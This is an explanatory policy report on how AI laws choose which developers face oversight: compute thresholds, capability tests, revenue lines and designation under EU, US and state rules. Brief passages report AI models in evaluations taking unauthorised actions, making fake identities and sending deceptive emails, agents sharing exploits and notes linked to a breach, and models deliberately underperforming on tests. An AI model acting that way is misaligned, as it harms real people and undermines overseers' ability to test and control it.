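# Choosing what triggers AI oversight: compute, capability, reach or designation

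## What an oversight trigger is and how it can fail

Laws on artificial intelligence usually reserve their heavier duties, such as outside audits or reports of serious incidents, for a small group of "frontier" developers, roughly those making the most capable general-purpose models of the day. An oversight trigger is the test a law uses to decide which developers belong to this group.

On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the third state law on frontier AI after those of California and New York. It is the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), and before then someone has to decide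 which companies must be audited. Sources define "frontier" differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to general-purpose models and systems that perform at most a year behind the best. The bill, *SB0315* (Illinois General Assembly), applies it to any foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so a model can meet either definition without meeting the other.

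The choice of trigger is hard to undo. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, count it among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The choice also spreads between states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, so a mistake in one state's trigger is likely to appear in all three.

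### Training, inference and open weights

Developers train a model by having a computer adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, not the number per second. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion operations.

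Inference is the stage after training, when the finished model computes answers to requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how extra computing power at this stage lets a system solve harder problems, so what a model can do is not fixed when training ends. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing compute rules, found that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

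An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can count its users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control at release. Open-weight models matter for triggers because they are not far behind the leading closed models. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gap at less than a year. Many open-weight models are also small, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that compute-based rules work well for organising the duties of those who train the most advanced models but provide fewer ways to control small models that run on consumer hardware.

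### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger has a unit, a thing measured, a threshold, and a legal effect. Lawmakers can get any one of these wrong even if the others are right.

The unit is what the law covers, which may be a model, a company, a service, or an activity such as training models above a certain size. Laws often apply a test to one unit and place the duties on another. In Illinois, the test applies to the model, but the developer must pay for the audit. Lawmakers also choose between covering the model and covering the system around it, since the same model can do more or less harm depending on its tools and safeguards. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends drawing the boundary between model and system where the duties attach, regardless of everyday usage.

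A trigger can measure computing power, a test score, users, revenue or spending. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, House Bill 4668, that uses spending instead of compute. It covers developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including at least $5 million on one model. The line, or threshold, is the number at which a trigger applies. Some triggers have no threshold. An activity test, for example, covers any company that does a certain thing, at whatever scale.

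The legal effect of a trigger is easy to overlook, but it determines how much harm an error in the other parts does. Crossing the line may bring the duties automatically, as it does under California's SB 53, the 2025 law that Illinois copied. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a developer with enough compute and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework and a report on each model it releases, while one that reaches only the compute line owes a high-level report. Alternatively, the law may create a rebuttable presumption, under which whoever crosses the line is covered until they show that they should not be. The European Union's AI Act treats its compute line of 10^25 FLOP this way, and it also has other routes to coverage. Or crossing the line may only expose a company to designation, in which an authority examines the case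 and decides whether to name the company. A crude measure does less damage under a presumption or a designation, because somebody can correct its errors.

### Four ways to fail

A false negative is a dangerous model or company that the trigger does not cover. California's legislature anticipated this possibility in the findings of SB 53, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

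A false positive is a harmless model or company that the trigger covers. Lawyers call false negatives under-inclusiveness and false positives over-inclusiveness. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) bases the objection to over-inclusiveness on the principle of proportionality, under which a law may not go further than its purpose requires. It bases the objection to under-inclusiveness on effectiveness. The paper criticises the term "artificial intelligence", which would cover programs that play board games if used as a legal trigger.

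Gaming is a change in behaviour, structure or measurement that keeps a company outside the trigger without making anything safer. A developer that stays outside it by building a less dangerous model is not gaming it, because that serves the law's purpose. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", where firms might train models with just under 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million.

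Durability is how long a trigger keeps selecting the cases it was written for. A fixed threshold can become outdated in two ways. More ordinary models exceed it as chips get cheaper, which adds false positives, and dangerous models can fall below it as training methods improve. To address this, California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend updates, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general make rules, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the legislature removed that power. Because the department can only recommend changes, the legislature must pass a new act to move the threshold.

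To see how the first two failures relate, suppose there are 100 developers, 10 of them dangerous, and a trigger covers 20 of the 100.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not covered | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The trigger misses 2 of the 10 dangerous developers (20%) and covers 12 of the 90 harmless ones (13%). As a result, 12 of the 20 companies under oversight (60%) do not need it, even though both error rates sound tolerable. This happens whenever dangerous cases are rare, so a trade association can truthfully complain that most covered firms are harmless even when the trigger works rather well.

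If the legislature lowers the line until it covers 35 developers, including all 10 dangerous ones, the misses fall to zero and the needless burdens rise from 12 to 25. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. Let M be the average harm that oversight would have prevented in a missed case, and B the average harm from a needless burden. The total harm is 2M + 12B under the first trigger and 25B under the second, so the lower line is better if M is more than 6.5 times B. That condition looks easy to meet for a duty that could stop a catastrophe. It is less obvious for a light duty such as publishing a report, because B is small but M is also small, since a report prevents less harm.

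Moving the line only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, lawmakers need a measure that tracks danger more closely. Gaming makes a measure track danger less closely. If one of the eight dangerous developers that the first trigger caught rearranges its books to escape, the misses rise from 20% to 30% and the world is no safer. The example also makes triggers look easier to assess than they are, because in practice nobody has the list of the ten dangerous developers. If regulators had it, they could write the names into the law. Instead, they have to judge error rates from indirect evidence. Brundage and colleagues observe that people also differ in which kind of error they will tolerate. One remedy they consider is to let technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly, though they expect some imprecision to remain.

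### Precise rules and flexible standards

These choices reflect an old question in legal theory, which is whether to write a law as a rule, such as "do not drive above 55 miles an hour", or as a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, and a standard takes more work to apply because somebody must decide what it means each time. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow stresses that precision is a separate matter, since either kind of law can draw fine or coarse distinctions.

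A compute threshold is close to a pure rule, because a developer can add up its operations and know whether it is covered. "Any model that poses a serious risk to the public" would be a standard. It would in principle cover exactly the right cases, but no developer could be sure whether its model was one of them. Constitutional law limits how vague a statute can be. Schuett cites the American doctrine that a statute is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning, and the EU principle of legal certainty, which entitles people to know their obligations precisely. He adds that a definition should be easy to apply with the information usually available, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. A FLOP count is much more precise than a phrase like "serious risk" but much less flexible.

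Kaplow's reasoning does not clearly favor either rules or standards for frontier AI. Rules are worth the effort of drafting when the same situation recurs thousands of times, as it does on a motorway. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an authority could examine each one. But if a court decides what a standard requires only after a disaster, the decision comes too late to prevent it. Designation is meant to combine the advantages of both: the authority applies a flexible standard, but does so in advance and to a named company, which knows its position from that day. The process is slower, and the company can challenge the decision.

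Most legislatures have preferred rules, and rules rely on proxies. Brundage and colleagues explain that an imperfect proxy is often easier to administer and communicate than the capability that matters, and more predictable for the companies it may cover.

### What the California Report asks of a threshold

The fullest official treatment of the problem is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it from three academic leaders in September 2024, the month he vetoed a frontier AI bill, and it was published in June 2025. Its chapter on scope defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. (In the narrower sense, "threshold" means only the number.) Such a rule spares some organisations a burden that might stifle them and focuses regulators'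 attention on the cases that deserve it.

The chapter sorts thresholds into four kinds by the property they measure, each with a precedent in another field of American or European law.

| Property | Possible test for AI | Existing precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Workplace injury records: partial exemption for firms with at most 10 employees |
| Cost | Compute needed to build the model | Clean air permits: plants that emit, or could emit, 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
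| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products: at most 100 parts per million of lead in accessible parts |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU online platforms: at least 45 million monthly users |

The choice of trigger depends first on the law's purpose. If the aim is to shelter start-ups, headcount or revenue will do. A law against misuse of dangerous capabilities should use test results, and one concerned with large-scale disruption should use impact. Bommasani and colleagues then add practical constraints that conflict with this principle. One is how early anyone can know whether a model meets the trigger. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but test results exist only once the model does, and impact shows only after release. A law cannot sensibly regulate how a company handles its training data if the company learns only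 a year later that it is covered. People must also agree on how to measure the quantity, or disputes about method will stall implementation.

The last constraint is whether outsiders can check which companies meet the trigger. The report cites an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. Many disclosed nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether those companies were exempt or breaking the law, a problem known as "null compliance". Other researchers can repeat a risk evaluation, but checking training compute may require information from inside data centres, and the size of a training dataset may be impossible to observe.

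Bommasani and colleagues are wary of generic company-level tests because DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, built highly influential models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had modest headcounts by the usual measures of business size. A huge firm in another industry, meanwhile, might only be trying AI out. They would not use training compute alone, but think it may serve as an easy first filter. They think risk evaluations and observed impact best match the purpose of safety law but are the hardest to put into practice, because nobody has settled which evaluations to trust and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. Whatever mix of metrics is used, they want a way to replace the metrics as well as change the thresholds. SB 53, which followed within months, combined a compute threshold, which acts as a filter, with a revenue threshold, which protects smaller firms. That is consistent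 with parts of their advice, but it leaves out risk evaluations and observed impact, the two measures they thought closest to the risk.

### Why broadcasting, finance and telecom

AI triggers have a short record. The first prominent compute threshold appeared in a 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. Regulators in older fields have set similar triggers for decades, and companies have had that long to respond. Three sectors are especially useful to study because each has used a different test that lawmakers now propose for AI. Broadcasting regulators have long counted audiences, so they have had to define what counts as reaching someone. Financial authorities have designated individual firms whose failure could endanger the financial system, and some of those firms have contested the designation. Telecom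 law has based a company's duties on the kind of service it offers, and much of the dispute has been about how to classify new services.

Those sectors involved different harms, such as concentrated media ownership or bank runs, and none of the three regulated anything by the computing power that went into it. The comparison is therefore most useful for assessing reach, designation and activity tests, and much less useful for assessing training compute.

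## The case for training compute

The case for training compute has to rest on the measure's own merits, because the older fields offer no precedent for it. The idea entered law with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to notify the federal government of any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies above either threshold also had to report how they protected the model's weights from theft and what they had learned from red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour.

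President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, leaving little experience to learn from. Nine months after the signing, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. The threshold outlasted the order, and American states then adopted it. The argument for counting operations also survived, and it is stronger than its critics sometimes acknowledge.

### Why count operations

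*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting data it has not seen falls smoothly as the developer adds compute, data and parameters. Models with lower error can usually do more, which makes them more useful to someone planning an attack. More people also come to rely on more capable models, so a failure does more harm.

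A model's abilities do not improve evenly as its error falls. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the skill appeared rather suddenly. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises from 3% to 59%, which looks like a leap on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* replies that partial success often doesn't count in real life either, since a self-driving car, for example, has to be judged by how often it crashes. On either account, nobody can confidently predict what a model trained at a new scale will be able to do, which is a good reason to examine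 the largest training runs most closely.

Compute also has the timing advantage that the California Report noted. A frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so the developer already has to calculate the number of operations to plan it. A law can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold is also hard to avoid, because with a given training method, less compute produces a weaker model.

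Outsiders can check a training compute figure, at least in principle. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and an inspector could estimate the number of operations from the bill without seeing the training data or the model's design. This looks like the weakest part of the argument, because a developer that owns its data centres receives no bill, so the problem of access that the California Report raised remains.

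Finally, compute costs money. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff and earlier experiments. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they admit is optimistic. A university laboratory or young company that cannot spend that much is outside the law from the start, without having to pay for tests to show it.

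### The arithmetic

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

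Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the threshold in the American state laws. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at top speed. At that rate, the training run would have taken 20,000 of them ten weeks, and it would have taken longer in practice because no real run reaches top speed.

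A developer can also count from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours:

200,000 × 3,600 seconds × (3 × 10^14 operations per second) × 50% ≈ 10^23 FLOP

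Both methods produce estimates, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. An error that size makes no difference for Llama, but a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

Llama is a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. Many developers publish neither, so outsiders have to guess them before they can calculate training compute.

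### A filter and not a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler say that compute predicts error, error predicts ability and ability predicts risk, but only loosely at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. If nothing else connects compute to risk, the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack.

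Improvements made after the main training run further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), better prompting and access to tools can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. The upper end of that range is twice the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds.

They conclude that compute should be used only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Because compute is a crude measure, crossing the line should lead to duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer must keep in place. A few precautions can start at the compute line, as long as the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. American environmental regulators already work in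 this order, first checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carrying out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

### How the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act reserves its heavier duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. In 2024 that threshold already covered the leading models, including, by outside estimates, GPT-4. Biden's order set its threshold above every known model to cover the next generation.

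A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission takes this to mean that developers should estimate total training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life, in case later training pushes it over.

The developer can use the same notice to argue that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast test results. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, which assumes the risk exists. Its clearest argument is therefore that the model is less capable than the leading ones. The duties apply until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the argument. Since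 August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

Deciding which compute to count is as much a legal choice as a technical one. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, unless the data is public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, and one that merges the weights of several models must count the training of each. Developers may leave out safety testing and failed experiments. When they use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, they may also leave out the larger model's training. This exclusion helps some capable models stay below the threshold.

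Heim and Koessler favoured counting only the main training run, because scaling laws describe that stage, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total at the time, and recounting after every small change would burden many companies. These reasons were fair in early 2024, but the EU's broader count has held up better since. By that autumn, OpenAI's o1 had raised doubts about whether the main run still determined what a model could do. Even Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defends the thresholds, suggested counting reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) too.

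Many companies modify someone else's model instead of training their own from scratch. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated large and small models unequally.

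The rule has an odd result when the original model is very large. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify Llama without becoming a provider under this test, although a new model trained with that much compute would be over the systemic-risk line. The same gap exists for every original model above 3 × 10^25. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, which avoids the problem for the largest models but ignores the size of the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a deliberate choice that leaves most developers free to build on existing models.

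The guidelines also set a lower compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose model, and its developer has lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. The Commission also considers the range of tasks a model can do, so one that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

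### The laws that use 10^26

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase from Biden's order. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

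The revenue threshold was a political compromise. The legislative analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 53* records that lawmakers raised it from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Illinois has since required audits, also only of large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states together have created a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

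Law firms have given incompatible descriptions of the test in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* states that a frontier model must either exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, or be distilled from a model that does. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a revenue test has replaced the spending tests for developers, which were $5 million on a single model and $100 million in total.

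The confusion arose because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original text in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The amending act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the original article. The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), take effect on January 1, 2027. They keep the 10^26 and $500 million revenue thresholds but have no compute-cost test or distillation clause. Cooley is right, and the other description fits the repealed version.

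New York's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much as the EU's does. But New York is more lenient than the EU toward companies that modify other people's models, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. On a natural reading, a business that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model stays outside the law unless it uses another 10^26 operations of its own.

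New York's revenue threshold affects both a developer's duties and whether it faces civil penalties. The state divides the publication duties as California does, and every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The civil penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers, so a company with modest revenue that trains an enormous model faces none if it ignores its duties under the act.

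For large developers, New York's law comes close to the two steps that Heim and Koessler recommend. Compute and revenue determine who must write a safety framework. The framework must set capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, with safeguards based on the results, though the developer chooses the thresholds itself. Unlike the EU, New York doesn't give developers an opportunity for rebuttal. Its exceptions cover academic research at universities and certain state-backed research bodies, so a company with a very large but harmless model must still comply.

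South Korea uses the same threshold. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires companies to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of systems trained with very large amounts of compute. The act leaves the amount to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP.

| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government |
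| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; notice within two weeks |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 | Basic duties for all; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Duty to manage risks throughout the system's life |

### Is a crude proxy good enough?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked whether a law should look at the cost and computation behind a model or evaluate its actual risks. Critics of compute thresholds prefer evaluating risks. They are right that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and defenders of the thresholds agree.

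Defenders of compute thresholds reply that tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and that somebody has to decide which models to test. Transformer argues that without a filter, every new model would need testing, including thousands that nobody has reason to worry about. The largest companies could afford this but many start-ups could not, so a law meant to be more accurate would protect incumbents. In Transformer's view, two other possible filters, user numbers and spending, track a model's abilities even less well than compute does.

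This is a convincing case for having a cheap filter. Whether it also justifies ignoring the models below the threshold depends on how rare the dangerous ones are. Suppose that testing a model thoroughly costs $1 million, and that finding a danger in time prevents $1 billion of damage, roughly the minimum for a catastrophic risk under New York's law. Testing the models below the threshold is then worth the money if more than one in a thousand of them would otherwise do that much damage. Nobody has a good estimate of the share. It was reasonable to assume that it was far below one in a thousand when only the largest training runs produced highly capable models, but that assumption gets weaker as smaller models improve.

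## The case for measured capability

If smaller models can be dangerous too, lawmakers could test for danger directly instead of inferring it from size. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a model that can find and exploit software flaws, however much compute was used to train it. A compute threshold treats two equally large models alike even if only one has that skill, whereas a capability trigger covers only that one. A capability trigger can also cover a small model that gained the skill from fine-tuning, better tools or extra computing power at inference.

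A test result can also point to a remedy, which a FLOP count can't. If tests show that a model is good at finding flaws in widely used software, the obvious response is to give the owners of that software access to it first, so they can fix the flaws before attackers get the same help. That is roughly the idea behind Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order is the US government's main attempt to base a trigger on measured capability.

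### How a capability trigger works

A regulator must first choose which danger to test for, and a broad label can cover several separate skills. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the order, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. An agency that tested only the ability to find flaws might have concluded that little had changed.

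Somebody then has to turn the danger into tasks with checkable results. This is fairly easy for hacking, because testers can build a copy of a company's network, plant known weaknesses and ask the model to take control of a particular machine. Nobody can safely run the real task for biological weapons, so testers use written questions and harmless substitutes, and a high score on these is weaker evidence of danger than success on the hacking task.

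A capability test also needs a pass mark. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least half of the tasks. A model that solves 45% of such tasks in the long run should stay outside the law, but on a test with only 50 tasks, it will reach the pass mark by luck more than a quarter of the time. With 500 tasks, this happens about 1% of the time. More tasks make the score more reliable, but someone must still judge whether 50% is the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

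The score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the ability, which specialists call elicitation. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The 64% matters for an attacker who can try again unnoticed, so a test that allows one attempt understates the danger. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and testers who don't get around the refusals can mistake them for inability. AI companies therefore supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

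Trying hard to draw out a model's abilities has its own risks. For cyber evaluations in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access and switched off key safety filters. Two models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Even determined testers can miss an ability, especially when a model deliberately underperforms. A failed test may only mean that nobody found the right prompt, so it is weaker evidence than a success, which proves that the model has the skill.

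The last decision is who judges a model's capability. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a high score. A government has resources that companies lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and secure computing environments. OpenAI has an obvious interest in who regulates it, but the point about intelligence is hard to dispute, because a company can measure how well its model hacks without knowing which foreign groups are ready to use it.

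### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. Late that month, the White House was still negotiating for access, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, already had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, did not. By early May, the administration was reconsidering safety measures it had earlier dismissed, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). It dropped one version of an executive order on AI after companies complained of overregulation. An earlier draft had requested 90 days of early access to advanced models, but the signed order requests about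 a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tests for a single danger, "advanced cyber capabilities". It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

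The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. It lets developers ask whether a model they are still building will qualify. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

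The order is unusual among triggers because it places no duty on the developer of a covered model. The label isn't voluntary, though, and the developer can choose only whether to hand over the model. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA decides which models are covered using a benchmark the developer can neither see nor contest. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks.

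On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration showed it to selected companies the next day but had still not published it on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties such as which models it covers. Outsiders know about it from leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, and cites a person familiar with the briefing as saying that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies are taking part.

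Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. That makes the results more accurate, because testers examine nearly the same model that customers will use. But by then the company may have been using the model internally for months. OpenAI researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to agents involved in evaluating an unreleased model in early May. The agents had begun leaving one another notes and went on to share partial exploits, according to an account that Nolan summarises. A review in the last month before launch could easily come too late to prevent such an incident.

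### The exemption for open weights

Three unnamed people said that the framework leaves out open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told major developers the same thing on the day that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued for spreading American open-source AI around the world.

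The exemption fits badly with a capability trigger, because what a model can do does not depend on how its developer distributes it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so testing before release matters more for open weights than for closed ones.

The exemption for open-weight models makes a difference only once one of them is good enough at hacking to cross the threshold, which is when a test would be useful. One could defend the exemption on the grounds that open models do not yet match the leading American ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note. But models too weak to worry about will fall below the threshold anyway and need no exemption.

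Competition provides a better argument for the exemption. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are unlikely to send their models to an American intelligence agency, so a voluntary review of open weights would mostly delay their American rivals. That may well be true, but the exemption also excludes the foreign models that, as Nolan observes, worry Washington most. Some developers of open models do not welcome the exemption because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

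### Is it a licence?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that particular exports need a licence. The letter covered any transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, and Fable 5, the version meant for the public, went offline. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s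 return*.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do, because every developer now knows what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows the requirements for approval.

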